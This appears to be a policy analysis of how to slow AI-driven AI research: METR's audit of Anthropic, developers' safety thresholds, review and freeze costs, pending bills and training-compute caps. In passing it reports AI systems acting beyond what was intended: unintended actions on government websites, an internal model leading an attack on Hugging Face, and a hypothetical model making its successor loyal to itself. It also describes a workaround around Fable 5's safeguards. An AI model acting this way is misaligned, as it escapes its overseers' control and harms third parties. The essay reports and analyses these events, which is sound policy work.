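| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
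| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them matches progress in messier work.

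METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That can still meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that AI explain a substantial part of the doubling. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

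The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

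That reason should be taken seriously when the aim is to slow AI-driven AI research. One company's new method adds to its own software progress, and if an auditor publishes enough detail, the method adds to every other company's progress too. The same facts could go to a regulator in confidence without this effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting a report at all, and backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

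Anthropic also withdrew part of the audit midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. A regulator who wanted to limit research compute would need this information.

### What changed after 10 November

During METR's assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a filing. Zinner compares three versions of it. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its findings three days later, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

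On 10 November Anthropic stated in the filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. One day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model rather than the company's direction. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

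The declaration came five days after METR's assessment, but nothing public establishes that METR changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had the underlying data all along and had warned on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR may have made it harder for Anthropic to wait.

There is also no public sign that the declaration slowed any research. In the filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he presented them as progress towards his proposed principles for legislation, not as a response to the threshold.

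So far, accidents have slowed training more than reviews have. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the summer's misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to improve safety. That was in September, well before Anthropic declared its threshold met.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to do

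OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds and attach different responses to them. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the baseline speed, with AI a substantial cause | Monitoring, security and alignment work, and risk reports with outside review |
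| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do all the work of a research team | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal deployment |

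OpenAI's strictest response applies at its Critical level, which begins at a fivefold speed-up, or a year's progress in about ten weeks. That is far beyond anything METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's High level could begin much earlier, but the stronger security it requires mainly makes models harder to steal. This helps prevent a thief from using a stolen model to automate AI research, but it doesn't slow the developer's own AI-driven research.

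Google DeepMind's response comes closest to a sign-off, because it would require a safety case before large-scale internal use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Requiring one could delay the use of a new model for research, but the company would assess its own case, so this would not be outside review. No safety case has been needed yet under this requirement. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both research thresholds as not reached, and estimates about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one by late 2027.

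OpenAI has since proposed a stronger measure for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing. Meanwhile, it intends to automate more of its research. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals.

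### Auditors who stay

METR's staff left Anthropic at the end of October. In September, Amodei had promised a more lasting arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As the first step of a wider plan for pacing, he committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment during training. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

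The role Amodei describes for the auditors does not include approving or stopping research. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. But a bank supervisor belongs to an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas an embedded auditor would be at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei does expect other limits on speed to follow and wants the auditors to verify them, but without such limits they would only observe. After reading Anthropic's first filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would host the evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

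Developers may soon have less choice about whether to use auditors. The White House task force on AI has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors, but the hiring itself will not delay any research. An audit that began on the deadline and took as long as METR's would end in mid-March 2027. Unless developers must wait for the result, they will spend those eleven weeks building the next models. The deadline is more useful as preparation, because a government that later wants to require a sign-off will need people who already know how the companies work.

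### How much would a sign-off cost in speed?

Suppose a developer has to wait for approval but keeps using its previous model in the meantime. The loss then depends on the length of the review, how often new models arrive and how much better each one is at research. In the square-root case, the average speed of research, compared with having no review, is

speed = 1 − (w / T) × (1 − 1/√u)

Here w is the wait, T is the time between new models, and u is how many times more productive the new model makes research labour. With a new model every four months, the losses are:

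| Gain in labour from each new model | One-month review | Eleven-week review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5% slower | 12% slower |
| 2 times | 7% slower | 19% slower |
| 4 times | 13% slower | 32% slower |

These figures are modest, though they leave out how slower research also delays later models. A wait slows research most when each model is a large advance on the last, which is also when a government would most want one.

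A sign-off requirement slows research mostly through the chance of refusal, which has a much larger effect than a wait. If reviewers rejected three models in a row, each of which would have made labour 1.5 times as productive, the developer would be doing research with a model three generations old. Its labour would be about 3.4 times less productive than it could have been, and research would run at about 54% of the speed it would have reached without the refusals. The gap would widen with every further refusal, because better models would no longer be adding to research labour.

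Embedded auditors could shorten the automatic delay, because they would know a model before it was finished and might need only days to decide. That knowledge would also give them better grounds for refusing. A government that wanted the delay for its own sake could instead require developers to wait a fixed time after giving notice, which needs no reviewers.

### Are the reviewers independent enough, and are there enough of them?

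The most obvious weakness of the reviews so far is that METR needed Anthropic's permission. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic made no cuts and they did not change their conclusions. For the longer assessment, Anthropic could redact text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One team member had also been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

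Anthropic gave METR access again after METR said publicly that the February report was inadequately argued, and METR then said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration. But a company that expected a worse verdict could have refused access, and METR could not have insisted. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A legal right of access would solve most of this problem, as would a rule that sends the unredacted findings to a regulator. Requiring the reviewers' sign-off would further weaken the company's power over them, since a company that refused them access would not get approval.

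The shortage of reviewers is real but easy to exaggerate. METR's *Updates* list eight reviews, evaluations and tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models or monitoring between March and early November 2026, six of them at Anthropic. Some were small: one person spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. The eleven-week assessment took about half a year of one person's working time. Keeping a team that size at four frontier developers all year would take only ten people, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has already worked with several companies at once, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

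Ten people could track how fast research was going, but others would have to examine security, alignment and monitoring, or check how companies use their computing, as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes. Frontier developers also want to hire the people who can do this work, as the job offer showed. Money can pay for more positions, but training someone to understand a frontier developer's research takes time.

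Speed is a harder problem for opinions and audits. METR's review of the August report came out sixteen weeks after the date it covered. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they had doubled by then, and had grown by a factor of about 1.6 during the eleven-week assessment alone. Embedded auditors would reduce this lag, and so would basing decisions on forecasts, as Anthropic did on 10 November. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted the ones METR saw. A sign-off largely avoids the problem, because the model cannot start work until the reviewers have finished.

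Cotra objected in September that companies do not make standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, but sees both as valuable roles for outsiders to aim for.

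Without good methods for assessing a model, an audit can still report uncertain findings for readers to weigh, but reviewers who have to sign off must answer yes or no. If they have no agreed standard, they could approve everything or nothing. A first sign-off could be limited to questions that already have clear answers: whether a developer has started using a new model for research, whether it monitors its agents, and whether it has fixed the faults that earlier reviewers found. Broader questions about whether a model is safe would need a rule for inconclusive evidence, or a numerical limit on risk for assessors to apply. A rule of approving models when evidence is inconclusive would delay research by no more than the time the review takes, while a rule of refusing them could keep each new model out of research for years because good methods are lacking.

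## Does freezing deployment slow the research behind it?

If reviewers find something wrong with a new model, or cannot decide, a government may want to stop the developer from using it. This is usually called a deployment freeze, a term that covers two measures. A release freeze keeps the model from the public and paying customers, while an internal freeze keeps it from the developer's own staff and agents. The feedback loop depends on internal use, so an internal freeze slows it from the first day. A release freeze leaves the loop running and could speed it up for a while. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government both restricted releases, but neither imposed a full internal freeze.

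### The loop during a release freeze

Suppose a developer finishes a model and the government forbids its release for three months. The model can still write code and run experiments for its successor, so research labour (L) does not fall.

A freeze may also give the developer more chips for research, because it frees some of those needed to serve the new model to customers. If 60% of the developer's chips are used for research and 40% for serving customers, and the freeze frees half of those serving customers, research gets a third more computing. Once agents do most of the work, the developer can run a third more agents and a third more experiments, and research goes about a third faster. If all the freed chips go to experiments instead, research goes about 15% faster in the square-root case. The real gain would probably be smaller, since many customers would keep using older models. A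 required minimum of external inference would limit how many chips the developer could move to research.

Lost revenue slows research later, because a developer that cannot sell its best model earns less and can afford fewer chips the following year. In the example, three months of faster research bring four months' worth of progress, a gain of one month. If the lost revenue then left the developer with 10% less computing for research, that gain would take another ten months to disappear. A short freeze could therefore leave research further ahead than no freeze.

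A freeze on a single developer may not even reduce investment in the industry, because that developer's customers can buy from a rival. A freeze on every frontier developer would be more likely to reduce investment, though investors who expect the freeze to end might keep funding chip purchases.

A release freeze would also deprive a developer of some useful training data from customers. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, points out in *How to pace the US frontier* that developers could train models on records of how customers use them, though it raises this as a loophole in a different policy. Losing some of that data would slow the loop a little, but less as agents learn to generate good training data themselves.

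### What an internal freeze would change

An internal freeze immediately removes the newest model from research. Staff go back to the previous model, as they would while waiting for a sign-off, and the slowdown again depends on how much better the new model is at research. In the square-root case, a three-month freeze loses nearly a month of progress if the new model would have doubled labour productivity, and six weeks if it would have quadrupled it.

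Under an internal freeze, the developer keeps its chips, and it also keeps its revenue if it may still release the model. The freeze therefore costs the company less than one might expect, at least until it loses customers because its research has slowed.

How much a freeze slows research depends heavily on which models it covers and when it takes effect. If the rule applied to one named model, the developer could train a slightly different one and use that. If it applied only to finished models, researchers could work with a version saved partway through training. A rule that covered every model above a set level of capability, finished or not, would close both gaps. A developer that saw a freeze coming could also have the model write code and generate training data in advance, and only an immediate freeze would do much to prevent that.

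For released models, the freeze would have to cover every frontier developer's research use, whoever made the model. If Anthropic could sell a model but not use it for research, OpenAI could buy access and use it for research instead. Developers can also restrict what their customers do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately made the model give weaker answers to questions about building powerful AI models. The restriction was controversial, and it limited other people's research rather than Anthropic's own.

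Anyone can check a release freeze by trying to use the model, but to check a freeze on internal use, an auditor needs access to the developer's systems. A total ban on internal use is the simplest to enforce, because the auditor only has to check whether the model is running. But safety researchers need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, and once the rule allows that, the auditor has to judge what each job is for. For a related rule on research use, the AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

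An internal freeze makes most sense when a developer has caught a particular model misbehaving. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a model that tries to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people. Slowing all research would probably help, but the developer mainly needs to withdraw that model until it has a good fix. A release freeze would leave the model in internal use, where it could do this kind of damage.

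### Two months of limited release for Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed the year's first major restriction on itself. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). Selected partners, including companies that run critical infrastructure, could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though it was less clear how much better the model was at finding them (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026).

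About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of the same class that ordinary customers could use. Its safeguards blocked some requests about hacking and biology. Anthropic continued to reserve a separate Mythos version for approved organisations.

Anthropic continued its research with the new model. AI's share of the company's research rose sharply between March and August, a period that includes the whole restriction. This shows that a developer can keep its best model from the public while giving AI a much larger part in research, but not whether an earlier release would have made Anthropic faster or slower.

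### The order to withdraw Fable 5

In early June, Roll Call reported on an executive order by President Trump that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On the afternoon of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government gave Anthropic a mandatory order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

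The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said a demonstration of this method had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Such a halt would still have allowed research to continue.

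The Office of Rep. Lieu, which was promoting a bill to require a shutdown mechanism for AI systems, said the Department of Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the models down. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Fable 5 later returned, and by 1 September, less than twelve weeks after the order, Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.1.

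Because the order covered foreign employees, it came close to a partial internal freeze, probably by accident. Suppose that 40% of a developer's researchers were foreign nationals and that its new model had doubled each researcher's productivity compared with the old one. If the foreign nationals had to return to the old model, total research labour would fall by a fifth, and in the square-root case research would slow by about 11%. American colleagues could reduce the loss by running the agents themselves and sharing the results. Anthropic did not say in its statement how the order affected its research, but the rise in AI's share of that research also spans this period.

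The third restriction was narrower. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In response, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limited what models could reach during tests, but not which models did research or how many. Anthropic continued to develop and release models, and had released Mythos 5.2 by 9 November. Cutting off its research agents as well would have prevented them from looking up papers or downloading software, and might have had a larger effect on the loop.

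### Would the new bills reach internal use?

The June order relied on a law written for exports, and several proposals would give the government a clearer power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December (news release, Targeted News Service). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the bill as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking, under a new regulator in the Department of Commerce. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider this in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

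If only release needs approval, a developer could use a model for its own research while waiting for the regulator's decision. The longer the decision took, the further the developer's internal models would get ahead of those available to the public. If the developer built a new model every four months and approval took four months, it would have the next model by the time the public got the current one. The developer might not mind the delay much if its competitors faced the same one.

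The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate asking for more examination of models before developers deploy them, "both internally and externally", and for mandatory independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter.

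Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. This delay is the Act's drawback, because at METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow 32-fold before those measures began.

Anthropic's proposed federal bill would make it much harder to block a model. Politico published a leaked draft in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, the thresholds in California's law. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An independent evaluator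 who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it to the Department of Commerce, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

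Anthropic reasonably complained that the June order came with little explanation. The company said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. A court hearing would provide such a process, but it takes time, and the model could continue doing research until it ended.

The draft mentions internal use, but mainly to protect it. According to TechSpot, no other federal department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The judge would decide whether to stop the model's release. Hashim credits the draft with some useful provisions on automated AI research and on models that escape containment. But a model that doubled the speed of research would not meet the threshold for a block unless it also threatened one of the listed disasters. After the criticism, Anthropic's head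 of federal affairs said the company would revise the part of the bill that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives text, uses the same threshold figures but counts risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. This shows that the size of the threshold is not the main obstacle.

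| Proposal | Who could block a model | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Department of Commerce | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, through tests before internal deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request | The block applies to release, and other agencies could not restrict internal use |

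### Other reasons to freeze a release

A release freeze can still be the right response to the danger of misuse. If a model would help people hack into hospitals or make a biological weapon, withholding it from them reduces the harm directly. The limited release of Mythos Preview did this and also gave defenders about two months to fix their software before a model of the same class went on general sale. An alert tier for misuse could reasonably begin with a release freeze.

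A release freeze also makes copying harder. Rivals can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, but they need access to the better model. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, partly because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil from and weaker models and algorithms to steal. A release freeze only limits distillation. The company still has its newest model and the methods behind it, so a successful thief would also get all the progress made during the freeze.

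Less copying could slow the loop indirectly. Vonk (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Amodei's September essay on pacing ties the speed of American development to the country's lead over China. If a release freeze protected that lead, developers would have less reason to hurry. But they could also use the extra lead to keep automating research in private, which a release freeze would not prevent.

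### The gap between public and internal models

The main objection to release freezes is that they widen the gap between the models the public can use and those developers use themselves. The Mythos restriction alone kept the public at least two months behind, long enough for time horizons to grow by a factor of about 1.5. A six-month release freeze would multiply the existing gap by 3.2. Voters and officials would judge AI by models that could handle tasks less than a third as long as those handled by the models developers were already using to build the next generation.

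Some of the most serious risks already come from models the public never sees. Vonk notes that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, led the attack on Hugging Face, and that METR was not allowed to query the model during its investigation. In its September letter, ARI's coalition complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". A release freeze would keep more models out of public view.

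Freezing deployment would also mean that fewer people looked for faults. Before launch, Anthropic, two governments' experts and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. Within three days of its release, researchers at Amazon had found the workaround that led to the June order. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the workaround was trivial, but that dispute began only after outsiders could use the model.

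Limited release reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Under the Mythos arrangement, some outside organisations could study the model and prepare for it, although Anthropic chose which ones. A government could require developers to give regulators and independent researchers access during any release freeze, so that some outsiders can see what the developer's staff see.

An internal freeze can shrink the gap between internal and public models, or even reverse it, so that developers release a model some time before using it for research. Outsiders would then have a chance to find the model's faults before it helped to build its successor. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap", and a rule that only older models may do research would probably produce one. If a model were too dangerous to release, a government would need to freeze both its release and its internal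 use, because developers barred only from releasing it could still use it to help build something more capable.

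## How much would a cap on training compute slow progress?

A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer may use to train any one model, so it takes effect earlier than a freeze, which applies to models that already exist. The developer keeps its staff, agents and experiment compute, so neither labour (L) nor experiments (K) falls. The cap instead weakens the feedback from better models to labour. New algorithms still make the next model a better researcher, but the developer can't add to that gain by making the model as large as it would like.

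A cap on training compute can be fixed, for example at 10^26 operations, or it can rise by a set factor each year, so that training runs keep growing, but more slowly. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) argues for an indefinite fixed cap on the computation that goes into any one neural network, along with a limit on how fast the network runs. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof prefers a rising cap, because a six-month pause in training only postpones the most dangerous stage of development, whereas a slowly rising cap lengthens that stage, when safety research is most useful.

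Either kind of cap has to count all the training in a model's history. Otherwise a developer could improve an existing model over several runs, each just under the cap. Aguirre notes that training a new model with the help of an old one can also take much less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. A developer that already had a very large model when the cap began could use it this way to train better small ones.

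### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set compute thresholds for AI training, but none of them caps the size of a training run. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU law and 10^26 in the two state laws, and crossing it triggers duties such as reporting incidents.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of findings is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is five times the American thresholds and fifty times the European one. A developer that met its duties under these laws could legally train a model with a hundred times as much compute. The thresholds cover a growing number of models. Epoch AI projected that the number above 10^26 operations would rise from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

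### A treaty that would also restrict research

The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superhuman AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules:

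- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of both.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

People could keep using existing AI systems. But the ceiling is lower than the compute used to train several models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations), and Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. The treaty would therefore halt frontier training, which is far more than a lower alert tier would do. It is still useful here because drafting it required working out what would keep a ceiling effective for decades.

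Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. A training run of 10^24 operations could match Grok 4 after a little under six years at the slowest of these rates, and after about 18 months at the fastest. The coalition would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and eventually a few unmonitored chips might be enough to train a dangerous model. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and research that would make the rules harder to verify, such as better ways of training one model across many small, separate clusters.

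Barnett thinks a government would need some restrictions like these to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. But tracking researchers would work far less well once AI could do the research itself. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters.

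The treaty permits the use of existing models on the assumption that they are not dangerous in this way. That assumption is harder to make now that Anthropic's models complete about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision.

### How software can outrun a cap

How much a cap on training compute would slow progress depends heavily on software. Researchers multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, which measures how much compute the old software would have needed to get the same result. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If a cap limits the growth in training compute to twofold and software efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows sixfold.

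Sixfold sounds like much less than fifteenfold, but capabilities tend to rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of open models, in which the algorithms stay the same and the training compute varies. Over about four orders of magnitude, each multiplication of compute lengthened time horizons by roughly the same factor, although the gains shrank somewhat at the top. On a logarithmic scale, the speed of progress under a cap, compared with the speed without one, is

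speed = log(c × s) / log(5 × s)

Here c is the yearly growth in compute that the cap allows, and s is the yearly growth in software efficiency. In the example, log 6 / log 15 is 0.66, so progress continues at about two thirds of its former speed. If AI then raises software growth from threefold to ninefold a year, effective compute grows eighteenfold a year, which is faster than before the cap, even though the developer has complied with it throughout.

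The fivefold figure is well supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives that rate for frontier language models since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90% confidence interval at four to six. The estimates for software differ far more, partly because they measure different things:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
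- The forecaster Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, combines several estimates into 6.3-fold.
- Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to match a capability that some model has already reached.

The table shows the formula's result for each rate. The last column shows how much faster software would have to improve, again on a logarithmic scale, to offset a ceiling that doubles every year.

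| Growth in software efficiency | Speed left if the ceiling doubles yearly | Speed left if the ceiling is fixed | Software speed-up that cancels the doubling ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end, Epoch AI) | 60% | 30% | 2.3 times |
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 66% | 41% | 1.8 times |
| 6.3-fold (Eli) | 73% | 53% | 1.5 times |
| 10-fold (best guess, Epoch AI) | 77% | 59% | 1.4 times |
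| 60-fold (MIRI) | 84% | 72% | 1.2 times |

If software improves tenfold a year, a cap that doubles each year would lengthen the doubling time for time horizons from the present 3.6 months to about 4.7 months. Software progress would need to be only 1.4 times as fast to cancel that slowdown. Cotra's reasoning about Anthropic's threshold implies that software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall speed of progress. An acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic would therefore more than offset the cap's effect.

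A regulator could offset software progress by lowering the cap. If software improved ninefold a year, the regulator would have to lower the cap by a third every year to hold annual growth in effective compute to sixfold. It would also need to know how fast software was improving, but published estimates range from twofold to sixtyfold a year.

The cap would slow progress even less if training compute was going to grow more slowly anyway. About a third of past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If training compute would have grown only 2.5-fold a year without a cap, and software improved tenfold a year, a cap that let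 compute double each year would leave progress at 93% of its speed without the cap.

### Do better algorithms depend on larger training runs?

All these calculations assume that software improves equally fast regardless of the size of training runs. If many algorithms help only in large runs, a cap also slows software progress, and the table understates the cap's effect.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested for this dependence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to measure how much more computing it needed. At this small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the Transformer itself, together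 made training only 7.9 times more efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, it was 352 times. The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would find it harder both to discover such improvements and to benefit from them.

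Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of that study to estimate what would have happened if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, or grown 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In the formula above, a fixed ceiling would then slow progress to 23% of its former speed, compared with 42% if the ceiling did not affect software. Even 23% may be too high, because almost all the remaining efficiency gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers. Forethought therefore argues that a hard ceiling would work better than the treaty's drafters assumed, with less need to restrict research.

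Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends even more closely on compute. In their model, algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute allows, so halving the growth of all research compute eventually halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, they project that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If a cap on single runs held back software as strongly as a limit on all research compute, a ceiling that kept doubling would leave progress at 43% of its former speed, and a fixed ceiling would eventually stop it. But the model assumes that a shortage of labour never limits discovery, which rules out a runaway loop driven by AI researchers.

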